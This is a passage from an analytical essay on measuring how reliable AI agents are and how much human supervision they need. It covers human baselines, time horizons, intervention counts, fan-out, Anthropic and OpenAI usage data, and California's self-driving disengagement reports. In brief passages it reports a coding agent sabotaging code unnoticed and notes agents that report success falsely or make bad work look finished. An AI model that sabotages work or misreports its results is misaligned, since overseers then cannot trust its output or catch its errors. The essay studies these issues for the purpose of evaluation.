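Demanding perfection from an agent is unfair if the person it would replace also makes mistakes. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each original question without tools, and dropped every question that fewer than three of them got right. Even on the remaining questions, people were right 90.8% of the time, and 12 of the 18 models scored higher on a single try. Nobody measured how often one person would get all 16 answers right. If people's mistakes were random, they would do so about 21% of the time,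 but people probably repeat some mistakes and reliably avoid others.

People also fail at long tasks. In Ord's reading of METR's data, the professionals succeeded on about 50% of tasks lasting an hour and a half and more than 20% of tasks lasting 12 hours. With a constant risk of failure, the 12-hour rate would have been about 6%. Ord suggested that the decline might be slower because people are better than agents at correcting their earlier mistakes. It might also come from averaging people of different ability, just as mixing easy and hard tasks flattens an agent's curve.

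Some critics of METR's measure prefer a human-relative horizon, the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's professionals. Extrapolating the professionals' curve to one-month tasks gives a success rate of about 3%, so an AI with a 50% horizon of one month would be far more reliable than the professionals at tasks of that length. GPT-5's human-relative horizon was about four and a half hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon.

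The human-relative horizon is the point where the two success curves cross:

log t = (β log h − β_p log h_p) / (β − β_p)

Here h and β are the model's 50% horizon and slope, and h_p and β_p are the people's. When the two slopes are almost equal, the denominator is close to zero and the result can be very large. The agent with an eight-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 has a human-relative horizon of 43 hours when compared with people whose horizon is an hour and a half and whose slope is 0.3. If the people's slope is 0.4, the result rises to 228 hours, and if it is 0.5, to about 34,500 hours, or some 17 years of full-time work.

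On real data, Claude Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon came out at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The proposal's author warned against taking the figure literally and suggested the model had simply caught up with METR's professionals. If better-motivated people had succeeded about twice as often on the longest tasks, the same calculation would have given 36 minutes.

METR itself distrusts the professionals' failure rate. The professionals may not have had enough incentive to persist, and an employee who gets stuck at work can usually ask a colleague or take another day, so the rate is probably a poor estimate of how often employees fail.

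A more basic problem is that a model can raise its human-relative horizon by becoming less reliable. One reader of the proposal suspected that Claude Opus 4.5 owed its result partly to surprising failures on short tasks. Such failures flatten the model's curve and bring its slope closer to the people's. Suppose the example agent's slope falls from 0.6 to 0.5, while its 50% horizon stays at eight hours and the people's slope is 0.4. Its 80% horizon drops from 97 to 70 minutes, but its human-relative horizon rises from 228 hours to about 6,500. It rises because the flatter curve predicts more success on very long tasks, but nobody has tested performance on tasks that long.

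People fail too, which is a good reason not to require a 100% success rate from an agent. A fairer standard would be the success rate of the people who do the job now, under normal conditions, but METR's data do not provide that.

People and models fail at different things, even when their success rates are equal. On Humanity's First Exam, the kinds of question that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People were good at counting objects and poor at logical deduction, and models showed the opposite pattern. Models also tended to fail on the same questions as one another. For example, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on one question about spatial relationships. A second model checking the work may therefore miss an error that a person would easily notice.

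## Counting and timing human intervention

An agent that fails at one task in five can still save a firm work if a person notices each problem early and fixes it in a minute. METR's tests don't allow such help, but it is common at work, so companies and researchers also count how often people step in and time how long they spend helping. An intervention is any time a person corrects, redirects or answers an agent, or takes over from it, during a task.

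| Measure | Calculation | What someone must record |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per task | interventions / tasks | each intervention, its type and its task |
| Working time between interventions | agent's running time / interventions | when the agent starts and stops, and when a person steps in |
| Human minutes per task | people's time on the agent's tasks / tasks | time spent instructing, watching, answering, correcting and finishing by hand |
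| Share of sessions interrupted | sessions with at least one interruption / all sessions | whether anyone stopped the agent during the session |

Suppose an agent works on 20 tasks, each in its own session, for 600 minutes in total. Programmers interrupt it 30 times, in 12 of the sessions, and spend 150 minutes on it. That makes 1.5 interventions per task, 20 minutes of agent work per intervention, 7.5 human minutes per task and 60% of sessions interrupted.

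Software can log interruptions and running time automatically, but the time a person spends on the work is much harder to record. A log shows when a programmer typed a reply, but not whether they spent the previous ten minutes reading the agent's output or eating lunch.

### What counts as an intervention

In the example of the firm's database script, the agent asks to run a command on the old database, and the programmer allows it (an approval). The agent asks whether a blank field means that a customer has closed an account, and the programmer answers (a clarification). The programmer notices that the agent has confused two date formats and tells it so (a correction), then writes the last part of the script by hand (a takeover). The firm could count four interventions, or two if it leaves out approvals and clarifications.

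Published studies also count interventions differently. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a company case study, counts an intervention when a person must steer, correct or guide the work. The average was 2.9 per request and the median was 2, so a minority of requests needed a lot of help. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts approvals of actions that might break a security policy. Three interventions in one study may therefore mean a very different amount of help from three in the other.

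The security paper proposes two measures. HITL load (for "human in the loop") is the total number of interventions on the tasks an agent completes. TCR@k is the share of tasks the agent completes with at most k interventions each. TCR@0 is therefore the share completed without intervention, similar to the rate OpenAI reports for its own research tasks.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It completes four with no approvals, three with one approval each and one with five, and fails the other two. Its TCR@0 is 40%, its TCR@1 is 70%, and with unlimited approvals it completes 80%. Its HITL load is eight. If the agent had given up on the task that needed five approvals, its load would have been three, so a low load means little unless the completion rate is high.

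A count of interventions also doesn't show how much of the work the person did. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each do 20 tasks on websites with an agent's help, such as finding a flight within a budget. They counted each unbroken stretch of human control as one intervention, however many clicks it contained. On the ten tasks that everyone did, the agent acted for 93 seconds on average and the person for 24. One group of users rarely intervened, but when they did, it was usually late in the task, and they tended to finish it themselves. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculated a handback rate, the share of interventions after which the agent resumes work.

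Some interventions are needed only once. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes an agent system for materials science, splits the total into two parts:

H = H_cap + H_run

H_cap covers corrections that the team turned into permanent instructions, such as limits on which running programs the agent may stop. H_run covers the help that every run still needs. With 20 set-up interventions and two more in each run, the average per run is 22 over one run, four over ten runs and 2.2 over a hundred. *MatHarness* treats H_run as the true measure of autonomy. That is reasonable for a firm that repeats the same work, but a firm whose projects keep changing may have to keep making set-up interventions.

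### How many agents one person can run

Robotics researchers faced a similar problem in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, argued that full autonomy was a marginal goal and that robots should make the best use of human attention. Their theory uses two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator ignores it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. Together they give the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up, and the number of robots that one operator can run, which is called the fan-out:

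attention demand = IT / (NT + IT)

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Suppose an AI agent works alone for 40 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of a person's attention. Its attention demand is 10/50, or 20%, and the fan-out is 50/10, or five agents. While one agent works alone for 40 minutes, the person has time to spend 10 minutes on each of four others. If each agent stops while the person helps it, four agents are working at any moment.

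Doubling the neglect time to 80 minutes raises the fan-out to nine. Halving the interaction time to five minutes has the same effect, so clearer reports from the agent could help as much as greater ability.

Olsen and Wood tested the theory in *Fan-out* (2004) with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. Eight people competed for prizes, each with 18 robots available. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle, others bounced off obstacles, and the most advanced planned a route around any they could see. People kept an average of 1.5 of the simplest robots moving at once, 2.9 of the bouncing ones and 5.1 of the planners. The time a robot kept making progress after each command rose by a similar factor, as the theory predicts.

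The experiments also exposed two weaknesses in these measures. The researchers first tried to measure neglect time without a user, by giving a robot a random goal and waiting for it to stop. The resulting times were much too long, because real users redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end and gave it shorter goals when they didn't trust it. Slowing a robot down also raised its fan-out, because it took longer to reach an obstacle. People could run 4.4 of the bouncing robots at the lowest speed but only 1.6 at five times that speed. Running an AI agent on a slower computer would similarly increase its neglect time without getting any more work done.

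The formula also assumes that every agent gets attention as soon as it needs it. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added waiting times to the calculation for drones, and the predicted number that one operator could handle fell by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of what was going on. The number fell by 36% even in a highly automated system where operators dealt only with exceptions.

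Programmers who run several coding agents have similar trouble. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at a research organisation who had extensive experience of running agents in parallel. Eight usually ran three at once. If three is the most they can manage, each agent takes about a third of their attention. Interviewees missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was doing what. One person who ran five or six agents was almost constantly answering questions or redirecting them.

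Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that shows which agents need attention, and tested it with 16 developers on short coding tasks. With the dashboard, developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest, but they felt no more in control and no more successful at redirecting the agents. Finding the agent that needs help is only part of interaction time, because the person still has to understand what went wrong.

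### Fewer interventions that each take longer

A count of interventions is misleading if, as Thomas Kwa warned in METR's January note, the ones that remain take more work. The total depends on both their number and their length:

human minutes per task = interventions × average minutes each + minutes spent watching

Total intervention time doesn't distinguish frequent short interventions from rarer long ones. Six interventions of 5 minutes and three of 10 both take 30 minutes. The fan-out formula doesn't distinguish them either. An agent that works alone for 80 minutes and then needs 20 minutes of attention has a fan-out of five, as does one that works for 40 and needs 10.

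Kwa expected this but gave no data. It is plausible, because an agent that fixes its own simple mistakes leaves only the difficult ones for people, and after a longer run there is more to read before anyone can help. The maze experiment is evidence against it, because the effort per interaction, which Olsen and Wood calculated from the other measurements, was about the same for all three types of robot. But that result may not apply to coding agents. A robot stuck behind a rock poses much the same problem however clever it is, whereas a coding agent may have built an hour of work on top of a mistake.

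Interventions that take the same number of minutes can still differ in difficulty. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) ranks interventions by how much planning they need. Pausing a system and deciding when to restart it takes the least mental effort, controlling it by hand takes slightly more, and changing its rules or data takes still more because the person has to predict the effects.

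To test Kwa's objection, a firm would have to record the time people spend prompting the agent, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. METR suggests using screen recordings or detailed logs from programming software. Most large studies of agents in use have counted interventions without timing them.

### Anthropic's study of agents in use

The best-known of these studies, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), covers millions of interactions from two sources. The first is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the company could follow whole sessions. The second is the service customers use to build their own agents on Anthropic's models, where it could see many kinds of work, but only as separate actions, such as one command or one message. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had Claude classify the data and did not read the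 underlying conversations.

The researchers measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn, from when it started until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns grew much longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February or because people came back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

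The increase was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic concluded that models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them. Turn length is weak evidence for this, as the company partly acknowledges, because a better model may finish the same job in a shorter turn. The 45-minute figure is also not directly comparable with a time horizon, which is measured in human working time.

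People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise as they gain experience. New users who approve every action can reject a bad one before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, watch it and stop it when something goes wrong. They may also spot problems sooner or attempt harder tasks. Claude Code's settings also contribute, because it asks users to approve each action unless they turn this off.

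The experienced users were also heavy users. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Some of the difference may therefore come from comparing heavy users with light ones, rather than from practice.

The choice of unit matters too, because a user who interrupts more often per turn can interrupt less often per minute of the agent's work. Suppose a new user interrupts 5% of one-minute turns and an experienced user interrupts 9% of three-minute turns. The new user then interrupts once every 20 minutes, and the experienced user about once every 33.

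Users interrupted Claude for many reasons other than mistakes. They most often did so to give missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7% the user had already received enough help, and in 7% the user wanted to do the next step personally. Claude also stopped by itself to ask questions, usually to offer a choice between approaches. It stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

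Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is the study's best evidence that the agent needed less help. But Kwa's objection still applies, because Anthropic did not report how long the interventions took. If each had become 64% longer, people would have spent as much time per session on them as before.

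In the data from customers' own agents, 73% of actions appeared to have some human involvement and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. The figures for involvement are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test an agent's output fairly easily, so the results may not apply to law or medicine.

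### Newer figures from Claude Code and other agents

Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average. If a session has four turns and interruptions are independent, interrupting 5% of turns means interrupting 19% of sessions, and interrupting 9% of turns means interrupting 31%. A report that gives only "the interruption rate" could mean the share of turns or the share of sessions.

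The follow-up also found that each instruction typically led to about five actions when Claude judged the user to be a novice at the task, and twelve when it judged them to be an expert. The difference was smaller but remained after the researchers adjusted for the kind of work, its value and the model family. An employer could therefore get more work out of an agent between interventions by assigning someone with more expertise in the task to supervise it.

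*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent data and covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. By September, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code was 55 minutes, a little longer than in Anthropic's study. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns. In about a further 46%, they waited for the agent to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. The intervention rate is therefore 4.5% if only interruptions count, but about 50% if objections after the agent has stopped count too.

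Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite, with Claude asking questions in only about 3% of turns. The developers who shared their logs are early adopters and may work differently from other users, but neither study establishes why the findings differ.

### Ability, trust or inattention

A person can correct only the mistakes they notice, so the number of corrections depends on the supervisor as well as the agent:

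corrections = agent's mistakes × share that the person notices and acts on

Suppose one agent makes 10 mistakes and a careful programmer corrects 8 of them. Another makes 20, and a busy programmer corrects 4. Counting corrections makes the second agent look better because it received half as many, but its work still contains 16 mistakes, compared with 2 in the first agent's.

Surveys and experiments suggest that people often approve agents' actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords, 64% of developers often approved at least one without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers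 more careful. The share was 70% among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, compared with 43% among those who had not.

These are people's own accounts of their habits. Long and colleagues cite a more worrying experiment, in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice that the coding agent they worked with had sabotaged their code. Because so few noticed, a count of interventions would have made the agent look very dependable.

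Trust also differs from person to person, even for the same kind of work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2%. A firm comparing two agents should therefore have the same people supervise both, or assign supervisors at random. It should also recheck a sample of the runs in which nobody intervened, since a count of interventions leaves out mistakes that supervisors didn't notice.

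A low number of interventions can also hide a lot of effort. In the same survey, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Developers spend time reading unfamiliar code and keeping track of changes even when they don't intervene, and a count of interventions leaves that time out.

### The precedent of self-driving cars

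California has tried to monitor self-driving cars by counting interventions. From 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing the cars to report every disengagement, meaning any time the system failed and switched off or a safety driver had to take control for safety. Miles driven per disengagement gave a simple score, much like an agent's working time between interventions. Claims Journal (2020) called the reports the only standardised measure of the technology, and noted that many of the companies disputed their value.

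One problem was that companies tested their cars in different ways. The law firm Fenwick's article *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* points out that a company could improve its score by testing in easier conditions. The rules also gave little guidance on how to describe a disengagement. Drivers had to judge when safety required taking over, so a cautious driver would produce more disengagements than a relaxed one in the same car.

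The California DMV warned against using the reports to compare companies, and repeated the warning in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), which covers the year to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, still compared them in a press release, *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. It reported that Nuro's cars could not go 700 miles without human intervention, while Waymo's went nearly 20,000 and Zoox's 60,000.

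Zoox's score was three times as good as Waymo's, but companies did not have to report disengagements for vehicles with a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. By September 2025, Waymo's commercial service was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California, and none of them affected its score. Similarly, if a firm lets its agent do routine work unsupervised and counts interventions only on the difficult tasks that remain, its score could get worse as the agent takes over more of the work.

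California abolished the reports in April 2026. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must now report specific events, including hard braking during tests and system failures that force a test driver to take over. They must also report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive or retrieve it. Those reports must include how many minutes the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. All of these rules except the one on braking apply to commercial services as well as tests. A firm could similarly record how long each of its agents' failures held up work and what damage it did. Such a record would depend less on how closely anyone was watching.

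## Unaided completion of work that staff delegate

An employer can also measure agents on the work its staff give them. Some AI companies now do this with tasks from their own researchers and customers. Nobody has to invent these tasks, and they come with the vague instructions and old code that test suites leave out. But staff choose which tasks to delegate, nobody times a person doing the same work, and an AI model often judges the results.

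### From session logs to a success rate

The evaluator samples sessions from the agent's logs and identifies what the staff member asked for in each one. They then estimate how long a person would need for that task, and decide whether the agent finished it and whether anyone had to step in.

unaided completion rate = tasks completed with no intervention / tasks with a known outcome

Suppose a firm samples 100 tasks that would each take a person two to four hours. The agent completes 36 alone and 24 with help, and fails at 20. The outcome of the other 20 is unclear. Excluding the unclear tasks, the unaided completion rate is 36/80, or 45%, and the success rate with help allowed is 60/80, or 75%. Across all 100 tasks, the unaided rate would be 36% if the agent failed at all the unclear ones and 56% if it completed them all alone.

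*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts sessions into categories, to make these judgments about tasks from its research staff. OpenAI grouped the tasks by estimated human time and counted only those with a "ground truth" outcome, meaning evidence of how the work turned out. It excluded uncertain cases, and its chart of success rates omits points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

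Requiring evidence of the outcome gives some protection against agents that report success without achieving it. However, tasks with clear outcomes are probably the easiest to check, so this method brings back some of the bias of automatically scored tests.

OpenAI did not publish an error rate for the classifier, and described measures of this kind as "complex to develop and validate". Errors distort the results even when they are equally likely in both directions. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of unaided completions but wrongly counts 10% of other tasks as unaided completions. True rates of 20% and 85% would be measured as 26% and 78%, making the agent's performance look more uniform than it is. If newer models get better at making bad work look finished, the measured rate could rise without any real improvement.

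The estimates of how long tasks would take a person are another weak point. OpenAI groups tasks into bands that each span a factor of two, such as two to four hours and four to eight hours. Even the experts who estimated times for METR's tasks were often off by a factor of two to four. If OpenAI's estimates are no better, many tasks are in the wrong band, which makes success rates look more similar across bands than they really are.

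### OpenAI's results

OpenAI published new figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these unaided completion rates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also varied greatly by kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. The average rate alone would therefore mislead a manager deciding which of these tasks to delegate.

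The 25% figure counts only the coding tasks that agents completed without help. The other 75% includes any tasks they completed with help, although the summary of Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) describes all of these as failures. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that were still true in October, an unaided rate of 35% would imply a total success rate of at least 70%. OpenAI has since changed its method, and agents may need less help now, so the 70% is only an illustration of how an agent can be useful on far more tasks than it finishes alone.

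Conversely, some interventions are unnecessary. Staff who expect to watch an agent may give it a one-line instruction and add the details later. The task then counts as aided, even if the agent could have finished it alone with full instructions from the start.

Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "led". The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A task in which Claude did most of the work but needed two corrections could count towards Anthropic's 26% but not towards OpenAI's 46%. The denominators also differ, because OpenAI's rate covers only the tasks that staff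 gave to agents.

### Time horizons from delegated work

We can estimate a rough time horizon from the success rates for two bands by drawing METR's success curve through two points. Each point is at the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale, which is about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 0.69 | 0.46 |
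| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon would need about 19 months to double. The agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. How fast progress appears therefore depends on the success rate one chooses.

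The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to small changes in the measured rates, because both rates are far below 80%. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would have risen by only 11 minutes.

Anthropic has done a similar analysis of customers' work. Its January 2026 Economic Index report, part of a series on how people use Claude, drew on one million conversations from the Claude.ai chat service and one million transcripts from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The Decoder notes that the data came from November 2025, just before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and that Claude itself analysed the anonymised transcripts and estimated how long a person would have needed without AI.

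Anthropic reported that success on the API fell from about 60% on tasks of less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of more than five hours, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell so slowly with task length that the line would reach 50% only at about 19 hours. METR had estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the leading models of the time, at about two hours.

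The 19 hours measure a person and Claude working together rather than unaided work, because in a chat a person can split a long job into steps and correct each one before asking for the next. The 3.5 hours are closer to METR's measure, because API requests often come from programs, with nobody there to help. But businesses tend to automate requests they already know will work. Anthropic presented its chart as a complement to METR's analysis, and Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) quotes the company's caution that these "effective time horizons" may differ from those found with a consistent set of tasks.

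Both lines are also nearly flat, so small errors in the success rate change the estimated horizon a lot. On the API, success falls by roughly four percentage points each time the task length doubles. If Claude had overestimated its own success rate by five points, the true horizon would be less than half the estimate.

Google's internal figures suggest much shorter horizons. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the public document that describes the model, includes data on how Google staff use agents. Comparisons by Naam imply an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and twelve at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes calculated from the two bands. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some components of AI research, but that people remain involved and research as a whole has not sped up significantly.

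### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

On 21 November 2026, Naam published a comparison of these internal horizons with the horizons predicted from METR's chart. At 80% success, the predictions were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon of twelve minutes and 41 times Google's of nine minutes, or a little over six hours for both companies' models.

Because METR's suite cannot measure the newest models well, Naam converted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a time horizon. Such a conversion uses older models that have both an index score and a METR horizon to estimate how many index points correspond to a doubling of the horizon, then applies that rate to newer models.

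Suppose a model with an index score of 150 has a two-hour horizon, and the horizon doubles with every further 8 points. A model with a score of 166 would then have an eight-hour horizon. If a doubling takes 10 points instead, that model's horizon is only about six hours. The error grows as scores rise further above those of the models that METR has measured.

Naam also compares the internal horizons of OpenAI and Google with an estimated 26.7 hours for the leading edge of AI on 1 September, giving ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, gives ratios of 111 and 114.

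Critics objected that the Epoch index might be the wrong measure to convert. The objection is reasonable, since ten points need not mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale. But the conversion would have to be wrong by a factor of 33, or about five doublings, to explain the whole gap, and other evidence suggests the error is much smaller. Faisal reported a horizon of about a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra, and METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as its 80% horizons. Dividing forty hours by four to six gives an 80% horizon of about seven to ten hours, slightly longer than Naam's conversion implies.

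Another objection was that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam used little Anthropic data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Such a lead could help explain why the ratio for OpenAI is 133 against the leading edge but only 33 against OpenAI's own models. It can't explain the 33, because that comparison concerns only OpenAI's models.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Some of the tasks that staff delegate may be impossible for anyone, for example because the agent lacks access to a file or the idea behind an experiment is wrong. If 20% of tasks of every length are impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80% of them, and a very good but imperfect agent would have no 80% horizon. METR removes faulty tasks from its suite where it can, which a company cannot do with its history of delegated tasks.

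If 20% of the tasks in each band were impossible, the October rates of unaided success would rise to 57.5% on the possible two-to-four-hour tasks and 44% on the possible four-to-eight-hour ones. The 80% horizon on possible tasks would then be about 44 minutes instead of 16. That is a large correction, but it accounts for a factor of less than three in a 33-fold gap.

A difference in units could explain much more of the gap. METR times people who are new to a project, and in its small study of its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the usual maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the code, a prediction of 6.6 hours in METR's units becomes 22 to 79 minutes in OpenAI's. That is about 2 to 7 times the internal horizon of 12 minutes, rather than 33 times. Impossible tasks could explain all or most of the remaining gap, even without considering how messy real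 work is.

Nobody has shown that these corrections apply to OpenAI's data, but because they might, METR's chart and OpenAI's figures could both be accurate. Naam's comparison is good evidence that a manager who reads six hours off an extrapolated chart should not expect an agent to finish 80% of six-hour jobs. It is weaker evidence that the charts themselves are wrong, as Naam's title claims.

Naam also claims that the gap is growing. This depends on the 80% horizon, which barely rose in the calculation from the two bands. The 50% horizon in the same calculation doubled about every five months, compared with a reported 3.6 months for METR's latest results and seven months for METR's original trend.

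### When staff change what they delegate

All of these figures depend on which tasks people choose to give agents, and those choices change as agents improve. Suppose a firm's staff give an agent 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones in March. By October they trust it more and give it 40 easy tasks and 60 hard ones.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 70% | 85% |
| Success on hard tasks | 20% | 40% |
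| Share of tasks that are hard | 20% | 60% |
| Overall success rate | 60% | 58% |

The agent has become much better at both kinds of task, yet its overall rate has fallen. The firm can correct for this by keeping the mix of tasks fixed:

fixed-mix success rate = sum of (March share of each kind of task × its current success rate)

For October this gives 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 40%, or 76%, which is a fairer comparison with March's 60%.

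There is good evidence that people have begun to delegate longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It found that the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold between the start and the middle of 2026. This is a share of users, not of tasks, and the number of users grew more than fivefold over the same period, so the mix of users changed too. Anthropic expects the mix of tasks on its own services to change in a similar way, as tasks move from Claude.ai to the API when they become more reliable. Success rates on both could then change even if Claude stayed the same.

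OpenAI partly addresses this problem by using time bands, which means it compares two-to-four-hour tasks only with one another. But tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose a band contains only monitoring tasks, with a 79% success rate, and serving-code tasks, with a 25% success rate. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to three fifths, the band's success rate rises from 36% to 57% with no change in the agents.

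Changes in what staff delegate can exaggerate progress as well as hide it, and they may have exaggerated it at OpenAI. The company reported in September that agents' work had grown in every category since January, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring runs. A shift towards monitoring would raise the overall rate. OpenAI measured this growth by the amount of text agents wrote, not the number of tasks, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise from 23% to 46% came from a change in the mix of tasks. The company also warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents.

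People also get better at delegating. Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report, which covers a week of use in February, found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users. According to PPC Land, the difference remained after Anthropic controlled for the type of task, the model, the country and the use case. These users may write clearer instructions or know which requests to avoid. An employer benefits either way, but would be wrong to attribute all of the improvement to a new model.

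Random assignment avoids much of the selection problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants all worked on the same problem, speeding up a script that fine-tunes an AI model, and were randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Participants could not give the newer model harder work, so a change in delegation cannot explain the difference.

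The pilot used only one task, and it measured people working with a model, not the model alone. A firm could apply the same idea to unaided completion by sending each delegated task to the old or the new agent at random for a few weeks, without telling staff which they had, and comparing the success rates. To learn about the work that staff currently keep for themselves, it would also have to give the agents a random sample of that work.

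## Comparing AI output with work that clients accept

An agent's record on delegated work depends on which tasks staff choose to give it. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving agents jobs that professionals have already finished and asking people to compare the results. The agent has to produce the whole product, such as a legal memo or an animated advertisement, and the standard is what a customer would get from a person.

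Two measures of this kind appeared in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 39% on one and 1.7% on the other.

### GDPval

GPT-5 got the higher score on *GDPval*, OpenAI's attempt to cover a broad range of office work. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

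Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote that meets World Health Organization standards. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and bases its scores on these.

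The judges work in the same occupation as the person who wrote the task. They see the request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and rank them, which takes over an hour on average. Each model did every task three times, and three experts judged each result. The main score counts ties in the model's favour:

win-or-tie rate = (comparisons the model wins + comparisons it ties) / all comparisons

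Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original test with 47.6%. That is further from parity with the professionals than it looks, because ties count towards the score and two equally good competitors would each score above 50%. If judges called one comparison in five a tie, each competitor would win 40% and tie 20%, for a score of 60%.

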